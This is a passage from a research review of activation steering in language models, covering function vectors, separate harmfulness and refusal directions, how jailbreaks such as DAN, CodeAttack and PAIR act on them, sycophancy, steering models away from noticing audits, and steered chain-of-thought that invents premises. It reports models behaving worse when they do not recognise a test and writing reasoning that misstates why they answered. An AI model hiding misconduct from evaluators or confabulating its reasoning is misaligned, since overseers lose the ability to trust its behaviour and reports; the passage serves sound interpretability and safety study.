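|---|---|---|
| Correct run's activations, chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Correct run's activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Correct-minus-shuffled difference, enlarged to the vector's size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
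| Another task's function vector, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

In Qwen, the reference gain was 4.41, so the function vector's score of 0.544 means a gain of about 2.4, which multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 11. Copying in the correct run's activation at the chosen layer raised those odds by only about 6%.

The function vector also changed the model's activations far more than the prompt did. At the chosen layer, switching from the shuffled prompt to the correct one typically moved Qwen's activations by 2.74, while the function vector moved them by 210.80, or 77 times as far. In Llama, the vector was 26 times as large as the change from switching prompts. When Shih and colleagues shrank the vectors to the size of that change, almost all of the effect disappeared.

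So these vectors don't work by recreating the state that the correct prompt produces at that layer, but this doesn't show that they push an answer. Shih and colleagues added them at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, and the attention heads that supply them are all in later layers. The model's natural activation at layer 7 may contain little about the task because those heads haven't run yet. The vector could be supplying task information earlier than the model normally would.

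This would also explain why copying one layer's activations worked for Hendel and colleagues. They copied them at a middle layer, into a prompt with no examples. The later experiment copied an activation from about a quarter of the way through the model, and the remaining layers could still use the shuffled examples.

Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer in each model, and chose both because steering worked well there. They replaced only the last token's activation. The test could have missed a reading that the model spreads over several tokens or builds up over several layers.

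### Is it the direction or just the size?

A vector 77 times as long as the natural change might have an effect almost regardless of its direction, so the lower rows of the table show results for other vectors of the same length. In Llama, only the function vector for the right task worked. The vector for another task had no effect, and a random vector made the right answer less likely.

In Qwen, the vector for another task helped more than the vector for the past tense. A random direction did much less than either, so size alone can't explain the result. Perhaps adding a large vector from any task helps by making Qwen rely less on the shuffled examples, but Shih and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Without the other task's vector as a control, an engineer who saw the past-tense vector produce past tenses would naturally have concluded that it represented the past tense in the model.

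They also checked how long the model keeps depending on the added vector. They added it at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, which leaves in place anything the layers in between computed from it. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect vanished unless they subtracted the vector at layer 22 or later in Qwen, or layer 18 or later in Llama. The model evidently hadn't converted the vector into a separate record of the task early on. But subtracting the vector would also remove a reading that stayed in the residual stream until the late layers used it, so this test can't tell a changed reading from a pushed answer.

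In their relabelling test, Shih and colleagues kept the underlying question the same and had the model answer with one of two arbitrary labels. Label 0 stood for the right answer in half of the prompts, and label 1 in the other half. A vector that helped the model with the task should favour whichever label was right. In Qwen, steering changed the preference for label 0 over label 1 by about −1.4 when label 0 was right and by −0.8 when label 1 was right, so it favoured label 1 both times. In Llama, steering made almost no difference when label 0 was right and favoured label 0 by about 0.5 when label 1 was right. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels 93% of the time and Llama 70%, so both models had some ability to use them.

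This rules out the idea that the vectors carry a general signal for "the correct answer". It also suggests that a function vector that works well for producing a translated word can be useless or slightly harmful when the model has to express the same knowledge in another form.

### Different vectors, same behaviour

A steering vector can be compared directly with an edit that is known to replace a state, as Shih and colleagues did in their group-theory task. A function vector made the model give the intended next state 64% of the time, not far below the 80% for their state edit, but the two changes to the activations looked quite different. The function vector was 2.19 times as long as the state edit, and their cosine similarity was 0.254. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) At most 13.4% of the function vector's squared length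 lay in the 16 directions that held the state.

Shih and colleagues conclude that the function vector doesn't write directly to the state they had found. This is less clear than the percentages suggest, because the function vector is 2.19 times as long as the edit. Even with a cosine of 0.254, its component along the edit is about 56% as long as the edit itself. A small part of a vector can also produce most of its effect, as with the NormBank vectors, where 15.4% of the squared length produced nearly all of the effect. The function vector may have partly rewritten the state while also doing other things.

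Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why the shape of a vector is a poor guide to its effect. For a small enough change, a steering vector v alters the model's output scores by approximately

change in output ≈ αJv

where J is a matrix that describes how strongly each output score responds to each number in the activations. If the later layers ignore some direction v₀, then Jv₀ = 0, and

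J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

The later layers ignore v₀, so the vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect. For example, if the later layers used only the first of two numbers, (2, 0) and (2, 5) would be interchangeable, even though they point in quite different directions. No test of the outputs could show which was the "real" vector for a trait, a problem called non-identifiability.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this in practice by steering two models towards traits such as formality and politeness. Adding random vectors at right angles to the steering vector v barely changed how formal or polite a classifier judged the replies to be. They also built vectors for the same trait by two methods. These vectors had similar effects on the classifier's scores, even though their cosine similarity was as low as −0.54.

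These experiments support a weaker claim than the mathematics. Every combined vector in the first test still contained v, so the test doesn't show that an unrelated vector would do as well. Two vectors that both had little effect would pass the second test. The models' raw outputs also changed. In Qwen, the formality vector moved the next-token scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. The later layers clearly responded to the extra vector, even if the classifier didn't. This matters for instruction fidelity because two vectors could make replies equally formal while one also changed how the model interpreted the question.

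Other work has found that different vectors can sometimes have the same effect, but not always. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that vectors trained for the same function differ from one training run to the next. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), two ways of steering towards an author's style produced vectors almost exactly at right angles to each other. But *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that two replacements for a vector that improved reasoning, both trained to be at right angles to it, failed to match its performance.

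*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares the vectors' effects on activations rather than the vectors themselves. It found that vectors with little similarity could still bring the activations close to those produced by an ordinary prompt for the same behaviour. Activations that closely match those of a prompted run would be better evidence of a changed reading than a match between vectors, but the later layers might not use the matching part.

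### Vectors that pass harder tests

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) kept the vector the same and varied the wording of the request, using eight wordings for each of 12 tasks across six models. One wording might be "The opposite of X is" and another "antonym(X) =". Vectors from one wording usually worked on the others. For plurals in Gemma, accuracy was at least 99% on both familiar and unfamiliar wordings. For English-to-Spanish translation in one Llama model, accuracy was about 18 percentage points lower on unfamiliar wordings.

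Nadaf also passed the vectors through the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for words. A vector that directly favoured the answers should give high scores to words such as "cats" and "houses". The highest-scoring words were incoherent, even for vectors that produced the right answer more than 90% of the time. Nadaf takes this to mean that function vectors carry instructions for a computation rather than directly favouring answers.

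That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but checking the final step can only reveal a direct push. These vectors usually worked best when added between layers 2 and 8, so many later layers could still turn an unreadable vector into a preference for particular words. The models also seem to respond differently. In Mistral, the right answer became readable in the middle layers after steering, while in Llama and Gemma it often didn't, even though the steering worked just as well.

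*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) used a stricter test, in which the source of the edit couldn't supply the answer. The model had to find the next or previous item in a list, either the numbers 0 to 15 or the letters a to p. Shan subtracted the activations for "the number after 3" from those for "the number before 3", then added the difference while the model was working out the letter after i. If the edit changes "after" to "before", the model should move from j towards h. If the edit carries over the answer from the number task, the model should instead favour 2, or its counterpart c.

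The edit moved the model 55% of the way from the answer for "after" to the answer for "before", averaged over both directions between numbers and letters. Random vectors of the same length moved it about 3% of the way. Differences taken from the wrong pair of operations moved it 29% of the way, so around half of the effect was specific to the operation.

Shan had specified 36 combinations of wording, lists and operations in advance, and this was the only one to pass two separate rounds of testing. Most of the others never reached the steering stage because the unedited model wasn't accurate enough at the tasks. The result comes from one model at two neighbouring layers. It shows that an edit can change the operation while the model keeps using the original input, but not that steering usually does this.

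### Which test answers which question

A vector can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, Llama's function vector beat every control of equal size but stopped working at its natural size. The table shows what each test can contribute.

| What the engineer changes | Result expected from a changed reading | Result expected from a pushed answer | What the test can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
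| The input or the next step | The answer follows the altered task's rule | The same answer, or the same kind of answer, keeps appearing | Anything about tasks where nobody knows the rule |
| The meanings of the answer labels | The effect moves to the label with the right meaning | The effect stays with the old label | Whether the model judged the case differently or just favours one verdict |
| The wording of the request | The effect survives | The effect may weaken, if the push depends on the old wording | Whether a push that survives new wordings is at work |
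| The vector, replaced by the correct run's activation at one layer | The activation works too, if that layer and token hold the reading | The activation may do little | Whether the reading lies in other tokens or layers |
| The vector's size, reduced to the natural change | The effect survives, if the reading naturally forms there | The effect may vanish | Whether the vector supplies real task information earlier than usual |
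| The vector's direction, at the same size | Only vectors for the intended task work | Other vectors may work too | Whether a vector that passes is an unusually precise push |
| The layer at which the engineer subtracts the vector again | The effect survives early subtraction, if the model has already recorded the new task elsewhere | The effect disappears | Whether a reading was still waiting in the residual stream |

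## Does safety steering change how the model judges a request or only how it responds?

When a steered model refuses a harmless request, it may have judged the request harmful, or the steering may only have pushed it towards refusing. The user sees the same refusal either way. Earlier researchers had found a refusal direction in many chat models. Adding it to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness along a different direction, although researchers had often assumed that the refusal direction represented it.

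### Two tokens, two directions

Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the message ends and the model's reply begins. Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests without these tokens, which suggested that the refusal often forms there. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. The model has processed the entire instruction by either point.

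At the end of the instruction, the model's activations for harmful requests it accepted resembled those for harmful requests it refused, and its activations for harmless requests it wrongly refused resembled those for harmless requests it accepted. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, the activations grouped requests by whether the model was about to accept or refuse them. The activations seem to sort requests by harmfulness first and then by the coming response.

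The harmfulness and refusal directions are each the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, as Chua, Wu and colleagues explain in *HARC* (2026), a follow-up study. The harmfulness direction uses activations at the last token of the instruction, and the refusal direction uses those at the last token of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2. Adding either direction to the activations on a harmless request made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse it, so researchers couldn't tell from refusals alone what each direction does.

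### Asking whether the request could cause harm

Zhao and colleagues separated the directions with a reply inversion task. The prompt describes what the user wants, such as to make a cake, and then asks whether this could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that takes the request to be harmful must now give a reply that normally signals agreement. Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

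| What the user wants | Answer without steering | Answer when steered along harmfulness | Answer with the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

They conclude that steering along the harmfulness direction changes how the model perceives the request, while steering along the refusal direction triggers words that express refusal.

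The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker than it looks, because "No" is itself a typical word of refusal. A push towards refusing would favour "No" regardless of how the model judged the cake. The model might even have come to treat the cake as dangerous, with the push towards "No" hiding the change. In the more useful bomb example, the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which taken literally denies that making a bomb could cause harm. It would be odd for a vector built by subtracting harmless prompts from harmful ones to make a bomb seem safe, so a push towards "No" is the simpler explanation. However, the model gave a wrong answer to the question rather than declining to answer it.

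This objection doesn't apply to the result for the harmfulness direction, which led to refusals in ordinary prompts and to "Certainly" in the inverted one. A push towards refusal words can't explain both. The vector could still just favour the verdict "harmful". Asking a further question, such as who might get hurt and how, would help to rule that out. Zhao and colleagues could also have swapped the two answers, so that "No" meant the request was harmful, which would show whether the refusal direction affects the model's judgement at all.

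Reversing a question can also show that steering makes a model choose an answer without making it prefer that answer. *The Pain Axis* (2026) steered a model with a vector for pain and let it choose between two buttons, one that deleted the user's poems and photos of their children and one that deleted the user's spam folder. The steered model chose to delete the poems and photos 94% of the time, compared with 0% without steering and 19% with a random vector. For four similar pairs, the researchers then asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse. The steered model named the harmful button in response to both questions, so the researchers don't interpret its choices as an explicit preference for harm.

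### How separate are harmfulness and refusal?

Chua and colleagues found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five families of models, but how separate they are depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and differ most in layers 20 to 28. Adding a refusal vector near layer 12 may therefore also add much of the harmfulness direction, which could unintentionally change how the model judges the request.

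*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a sharper separation between harmfulness and refusal in a multilingual model. The difference between harmful and harmless requests was clearest at layer 9. The change in activations that accompanies a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer, and its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. These results may be compatible with those of Chua and colleagues, who built both of their directions by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so both would contain some of whatever distinguishes the two sets.

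Adding the harmfulness direction at layer 10 of the multilingual model affected refusal words, but the effect disappeared before the output. This differs from what Zhao and colleagues found, so steering along harmfulness doesn't reliably produce refusals in every model. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) also separates how a model judges a request from how it responds. It scores each request along the harmfulness direction to measure whether the model registers harm, and adds or removes the direction to test whether that information affects refusal. It concludes that models represent the harm in less common languages but fail to act on it.

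A direction can also separate harmful from harmless prompts just because the two kinds use different words. Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, followed one model, Olmo 3 7B, through its training. Even near the start, when the model had learned almost nothing, its directions separated the two kinds of prompt with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a language model reworded the test prompts, the score dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8, because the early directions were mostly picking up vocabulary. By the end of training, the score was high on the reworded prompts too, which suggests that the finished model's directions pick up more than vocabulary.

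*What Drives Representation Steering?* studies how refusal vectors take effect inside the model. When Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) froze the scores that determine which earlier tokens attention draws on, steering lost only 8.83% of its performance across three families of models. So the steered model can refuse without changing which parts of the request it draws on. The experiment doesn't rule out a changed judgement in the information that attention passes on.

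### Jailbreaks and a way to link the two directions

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Chua and colleagues measured Llama's activations along the harmfulness and refusal directions for three kinds of jailbreak that had succeeded. DAN, which asks the model to play a persona, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place, much as pushing the model's answer would. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code, suppressed both signals, so the model may have taken it for an ordinary programming request. PAIR, which rewords the request, suppressed the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal. The model still complied, so activity along the refusal direction evidently isn't enough to make a model refuse.

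Chua and colleagues then trained models so that a harmful prompt would activate both directions. For each such prompt, training reduces this quantity:

loss = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the harmfulness and refusal directions, and m is the level that both should reach. If m were 0.5, a prompt with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 would have a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training would strengthen only the refusal signal. The full method also applies a similar rule while the model writes its reply and trains the model on examples of refusals.

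| Llama-3.1-8B | Average success of four jailbreaks | Harmless prompts wrongly refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Refusal vector added under set conditions | 35.5% | 28.3% |
| Ordinary training on the same examples | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Training that links the two directions | 9.2% | 3.5% |

Ordinary training accounts for much of the drop in successful jailbreaks, but it more than doubled the number of wrongly refused prompts. Linking refusal to the model's own information about harm avoided that increase. This method can only work where the model has such information. CodeAttack still succeeded 29% of the time, down from 35%, because it activated neither direction enough for the training to strengthen.

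A refusal tells the user that the model isn't doing what they asked. But when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it also limited some answers without telling users. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, it did this for prompts about building highly capable AI, using methods that included steering vectors and changes to the prompt. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says Anthropic changed this within 48 hours after a strong negative reaction, and now switches visibly to another model, Opus 4.8. Before the change, a user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the question was too hard for Fable or Anthropic had made the answer worse.

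Steering for other traits can affect refusal too. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made jailbreaks more successful, while steering towards coordinating with other AIs made them less so. The traits' meanings don't fully explain these effects, so the researchers suspect that the vectors interfere with the directions that control refusal.

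### Does the user's opinion count as evidence?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users more than it should. Suppose a user says "I believe the answer is C" and the model drops its own correct answer, B. Steering might prevent this by reducing the weight the model gives to the user's opinion, or it might only make the model less likely to output C.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that such mistakes come from a usually helpful process, in which a model revises its answer because of new information in the prompt. They took questions that four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had answered correctly, and added a claim supporting a wrong option. The models followed the claim more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source than when it came from the user. The models also followed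 a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy.

The models agreed with the user about as often when told that only an independent grader would see their answer as when told that the user would see it. If they had agreed only to please the user, they should have agreed less when the user couldn't see the answer. The user does have some special influence, since the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. But most of the results fit a model that treats the user's opinion as evidence and gives it too much weight.

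This makes a low sycophancy score hard to interpret. On questions where the user's suggestion was right half the time, Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks less sycophantic, but it also ignores most good corrections.

### Steering against sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested steering on two smaller open models. They computed the average change in activations at the last token when the prompt included the user's wrong suggestion, then added a multiple of this vector at the same position. They chose the layer, strength and sign that most improved the score of the correct option relative to the suggested one. Because this procedure selects for better answers, the chosen steering could just as easily push the model's answer directly as change how the model weighs the suggestion.

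They compared steering with pruning, in which they set 1,000 of the model's billions of weights to zero. They chose weights that contributed to sycophantic answers and mattered little for other tasks. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows:

| Test | Original | Steered | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a plain suggestion or doubt | 57.4% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Gives in when the user wants a certain answer | 57.7% | 40.5% | 38.7% |
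| Gives in when the user objects to its answer | 84.7% | 83.2% | 48.6% |
| Reverses a moral verdict under pressure | 33.0% | 66.0% | 28.0% |
| Answers TriviaQA questions correctly | 62.4% | 21.6% | 61.6% |

Steering barely changed how often the model gave in to the user, except when the user said which answer they wanted. But on TriviaQA, which asks plain factual questions with no suggestion from the user, accuracy fell by about two-thirds. It should have stayed about the same if steering had only reduced the weight of suggestions, so the vector was clearly doing something else as well. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell much less (from 39.6% to 36.2%), but steering also barely changed how often plain suggestions swayed the model (from 51.3% to 50.3%).

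Pruning gives clearer evidence of a change in weighting. In the original Llama model, a user's wrong claim typically multiplied the odds of the claimed answer by about 270, compared with about 38 after pruning. For a correct claim from a reliable source, the factor fell from about 460 to about 17. The pruned model could still learn made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so it still used its context to some extent. But it seems to give less weight to claims about the answer, whoever makes them.

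Shapira and colleagues repeated their selection of weights using only claims from reliable sources. Of the weights selected, 30% in Qwen and 39% in Llama were the same as before. For weights chosen for factual recall, the overlap was about 1%. This supports the idea that models use some of the same weights to accept a user's mistake and a textbook's correction.

They also found that methods that made the open models follow users less made them follow credible sources less, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.90. That figure pools results from steering and from system prompts that warn against sycophancy, so it doesn't isolate the effect of steering. Steering reduced sycophancy too little in these two models to tell whether it changed how they weigh a suggestion.

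Side effects like these are common. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering for each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. The effects were often asymmetric, so steering for one behaviour could change another but not vice versa. The team could often predict from the unsteered model's activations whether a side effect would raise or lower a behaviour. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that steering fixed some answers and spoiled others. The activity of neighbouring behaviours helped distinguish the two outcomes, though with some overlap.

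### Steering a model away from noticing a test

Developers audit a model by placing it in staged situations, such as one where it could blackmail someone, and recording what it does. If the model recognises the situation as a test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Simon Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's report on its testing of the model, which left out the full results for three families of staged scenarios because the model had often remarked that they were tests. Anthropic also expected that the model had recognised many more of them without saying so.

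Researchers can steer against the activations linked to being tested and then repeat the audit. The staged request stays the same, but the steering is meant to change how the model interprets it, so that the model treats the situation as real.

When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned being in a test less often, and its rate of misaligned responses sometimes rose, according to *Tim Hua's Shortform*. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports a rise from 0% to 8%. Later models showed the same pattern. For Claude Opus 4.6, *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, a critical commentary, reports that the largest increases were in cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a similar result for Claude Mythos Preview.

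These models may well behave worse when they don't interpret a situation as a test, which would mean the ordinary audits overestimated how well they behave. But this explanation assumes that the steering changed how the model interpreted its situation and little else.

Steering might fail to change a model's belief that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model whose output contains a marker that responds to signs of a test. Telling the model in its system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker to nearly zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also test a model that is already in use. Steering vectors worked less well than the prompts. A vector labelled "deployment" could therefore leave a model treating the scenario as a test, in which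 case an audit that found no change in behaviour would be falsely reassuring.

Larger models may also be harder to steer in this way. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* used a vector for "owl" to try to make Gemma 3 models misidentify the caracara, which is a falcon. The smaller models gave the wrong answer, but the larger ones became incoherent before giving it. The experiment was small and used a simple vector, and the paper suggests that a known fact may be harder to override than a vague impression of being in a test.

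Steering could also make behaviour worse for reasons unrelated to the test. Staged scenarios often involve extreme harm, which may be part of why they look staged, so a vector that reduces the model's sense of being tested might also reduce its sense that a request is harmful. This is speculation, but it would fit the rise in cooperation with misuse, and vectors for unrelated traits have already been shown to affect jailbreaks. The steered audit would then overstate how badly the model behaves in real use, whereas incomplete steering would understate it.

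Auditors could base a check on the reply inversion task by steering the model as before, showing it the same harmful request, and asking whether the request could cause harm. If it answers "No", the steering may have changed more than whether the model believes it is being tested. If it answers "Yes" but still helps when asked to, the belief that nobody is testing it becomes a more likely explanation.

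## What does a steered model's written reasoning reveal?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it to check for mistakes and misbehaviour. If steering made a model read "multiply" as "add", a reader might catch the error when the model wrote "the function adds its inputs". If steering instead pushed the model directly towards the answer 7, the model might correctly calculate 12 and then answer 7 without explanation. But it could also write that the function adds, because that would justify the 7.

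*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) examines what models write when steering leads them to a wrong answer. The researchers tested two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether a conclusion followed from a few stated facts, whether a claim about sport was plausible, and whether an action was socially acceptable.

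### An answer before the reasoning

Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", so the colon was the last token before the model began to reason. Cox and colleagues averaged the model's activations at the colon when it went on to answer "yes", then subtracted the average when it went on to answer "no". They called the result w and first used it as a probe, a simple tool for predicting something from activations. The more closely the activations at a new prompt's colon aligned with w, the more strongly the probe predicted "yes".

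On three of the tasks, the probes nearly always scored above 0.9 (chance is 0.5). They scored lower on logical deduction, between 0.69 and 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most on that task, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. The model therefore probably worked out many of those answers while writing.

A model can still change an answer that a probe predicts. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, the models changed 52–78% of their answers about anachronisms but only 10–38% of those about social behaviour. The models often seem to start with an answer and keep it unless the written reasoning contradicts it.

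Cox and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer by adding a multiple of w at every token after the prompt. Answers changed in over half of cases. As a control, they used random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. These also changed some answers, and the rate levelled off at around 50%, as we would expect if a strong push in any direction leaves the model guessing. Steering along w worked better than the random vectors for every model and task. The gap was widest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which were less sensitive to the random vectors.

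### Invented premises and missing steps

Cox and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5-mini, judge whether all the premises in the reasoning behind the changed answers were true and whether the conclusion followed from them. In their illustration of confabulation, a steered model writes that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Free throws are part of basketball, so it validly concludes that "Lionel Messi shot a free throw" is plausible. The table uses that sentence to illustrate all four possible labels and gives the count for each label in a random sample of 200 real traces.

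| Label | Premises | Does the conclusion follow? | Example | Traces out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | True | Yes | Messi plays soccer, free throws belong to basketball, so it is implausible | 5 |
| Non-entailment | True | No | Messi plays soccer, free throws belong to basketball, so it is plausible | 40 |
| Confabulation | At least one false | Yes | Messi plays basketball, free throws belong to basketball, so it is plausible | 47 |
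| Hallucination | At least one false | No | Messi plays tennis, free throws belong to basketball, so it is plausible | 108 |

All 200 answers were wrong, so GPT-5-mini probably misclassified the five traces it labeled "sound". When it classified the same traces again, it gave 81.5% of them the same label, and the number labeled as hallucinations rose to 122.

Hallucination made up a growing share of the traces as steering became stronger, and it was most common in logical deduction. Some of these traces were close to breakdown. In one from Qwen 2.5 3B, the justification for an action was that it was a "choyevness". The proportions depend heavily on the model and task. An earlier post on this research, *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, covers Gemma 2 9B on the sports questions alone, with GPT-4 as the judge. Of 69 traces, it reports 34 as non-entailment and 31 as confabulation, leaving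 four of any other kind.

A careful reader can catch non-entailment, where the conclusion doesn't follow from the stated reasons, without knowing anything about the subject. For example, one steered model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then concluded that "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. Confabulation is harder to catch because the argument is valid, so the reader has to know or look up the facts it relies on, such as which sport Messi plays.

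### Which came first, the premise or the answer?

Confabulation looks like a changed reading of the request, since the model reasons normally from false information. But Cox and colleagues built the steering vector w from the model's answers and kept adding it while the model wrote both its premises and its conclusion. The steering may have already pushed the model toward answering "plausible", and the model may have invented a premise to fit. The trace would be coherent in either case, so its coherence doesn't show which one happened.

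The earlier post concludes that the model more likely planned its premises to support a predetermined answer than reasoned faithfully from beliefs that steering had corrupted. An implausible claim becomes plausible only if the athlete and the action belong to the same sport, and random false beliefs would rarely put both in the same sport. A fixation on one sport wouldn't explain the results either, because the traces mentioned many.

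The paper's own examples suggest a simpler explanation. Gemma correctly wrote that De'Aaron Fox plays basketball, then claimed that bicycle kicks are common in basketball. It also placed Sean Couturier in hockey and Adam Thielen in American football, both correctly, then falsely claimed that each man's action was common in his sport. A vector that represents plausibility could produce these sentences without any plan, by making the model more likely to call anything common in the sport it had just named. Cox and colleagues also interpret w as a general concept, such as plausibility, rather than as "my answer is A". If so, the steering may have influenced the premise and the answer separately.

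Cox and colleagues cite non-entailment, where the final answer doesn't follow from the written reasoning, as evidence that steering can change an answer without acting through that reasoning. This is convincing for those traces, but it doesn't explain how the confabulated ones arose. They also acknowledge that they steered the tokens of the final answer, so some of the effect may have come directly from steering those tokens.

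Even a model with a false belief about Messi is still judging whether the sentence is plausible, so it hasn't misread the request. Logical deduction is a better place to look for a misreading, because the prompt supplies all the premises. In one question, Mya finished a golf tournament below Ada and Mel finished above Ada, and the model had to judge whether "Ada finished first" was plausible. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, steered towards "yes", copied the fact about Mel correctly, but then wrote that this "means Ada finished above Mel" and answered yes.

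Anyone who compared that trace with the prompt would see the mistake. It is less clear that steering changed how the model read the question, because the model had just copied the sentence correctly and gets about a third of such questions wrong without steering.

A better experiment would steer the model only while it processes the prompt, then check whether it restates the question wrongly. The model might still misstate the question to fit an answer it had already chosen, so the researchers should also ask something else about the same tournament, such as who won. The model should say Ada if it had misread the result, and Mel if the steering had only made it favour "yes".

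*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* comes closer to this design. It identifies a direction that represents how correct the model rates each answer option. This direction is found at the end of the option's text, which the model processes before it writes any reasoning. Steering along it made models from three families invent reasoning for the option the researchers had chosen. This is better evidence that a model can settle on an answer first and find premises for it later. Invented reasoning was less common on questions that required step-by-step mathematics.

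### Steering the decision to use a tool

Models trained specifically to reason at length may be harder to steer in this way. When Cox and colleagues steered one such model, GPT-OSS 20B, with w, hardly more answers changed than with a random vector. This was true even for anachronisms, where the probe still predicted the answer well.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They steered the decision to call a tool, such as a search function. A probe could predict this decision with a score above 0.9 before the models had written any reasoning. At the highest strength, steering made Qwen call a tool in 62% of cases where it otherwise wouldn't have. With its reasoning mode switched off, the figure was 29%, so writing out its reasoning evidently didn't protect the model. Steering with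 vectors for an unrelated true-or-false decision never changed whether either model called a tool.

In one case, the user asked to play "Baby Shark" and the only available tool adjusted the volume. Without steering, Qwen explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it wrote that the request was "about playing music, not adjusting volume", and then decided to set the volume to 100. It still described the request correctly, so steering seems to have changed its choice of action rather than its understanding of the request.

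Two other models classified how the steered reasoning differed from the original, and they chose the same category for 58 of the 62 decisions that changed. In 53 of these, Qwen's reasoning included invented facts, default settings or user intentions that supported the tool call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. The larger category includes both invented intentions, which could come from a changed reading of the request, and invented default settings, which probably don't.

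Steering in the other direction sometimes changed how the model described the request. A user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the unsteered model searched for one. The steered model questioned whether "Pleasanton" needed a state after it, then told the user that the query was incomplete. Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the vector both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote, so the model might have read the request as incomplete from the start, or it might have looked for an objection after deciding not to search.

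### Changing the question partway through

Researchers can also put a false version of the question directly into the model's reasoning, so that it clearly comes before the answer. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, using six reasoning models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA on advanced science and MMLU on general facts. They inserted a step that either moved the options to different letters or changed the content of one option. Some steps began "Let me check the options again", and others claimed that a reliable correction had just arrived.

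Another model then recorded whether the reasoning corrected the false step or followed it. A model that corrects the step should keep its original conclusion, while one that follows it should change its conclusion to match, for example from B to A if the old option B is now labelled A.

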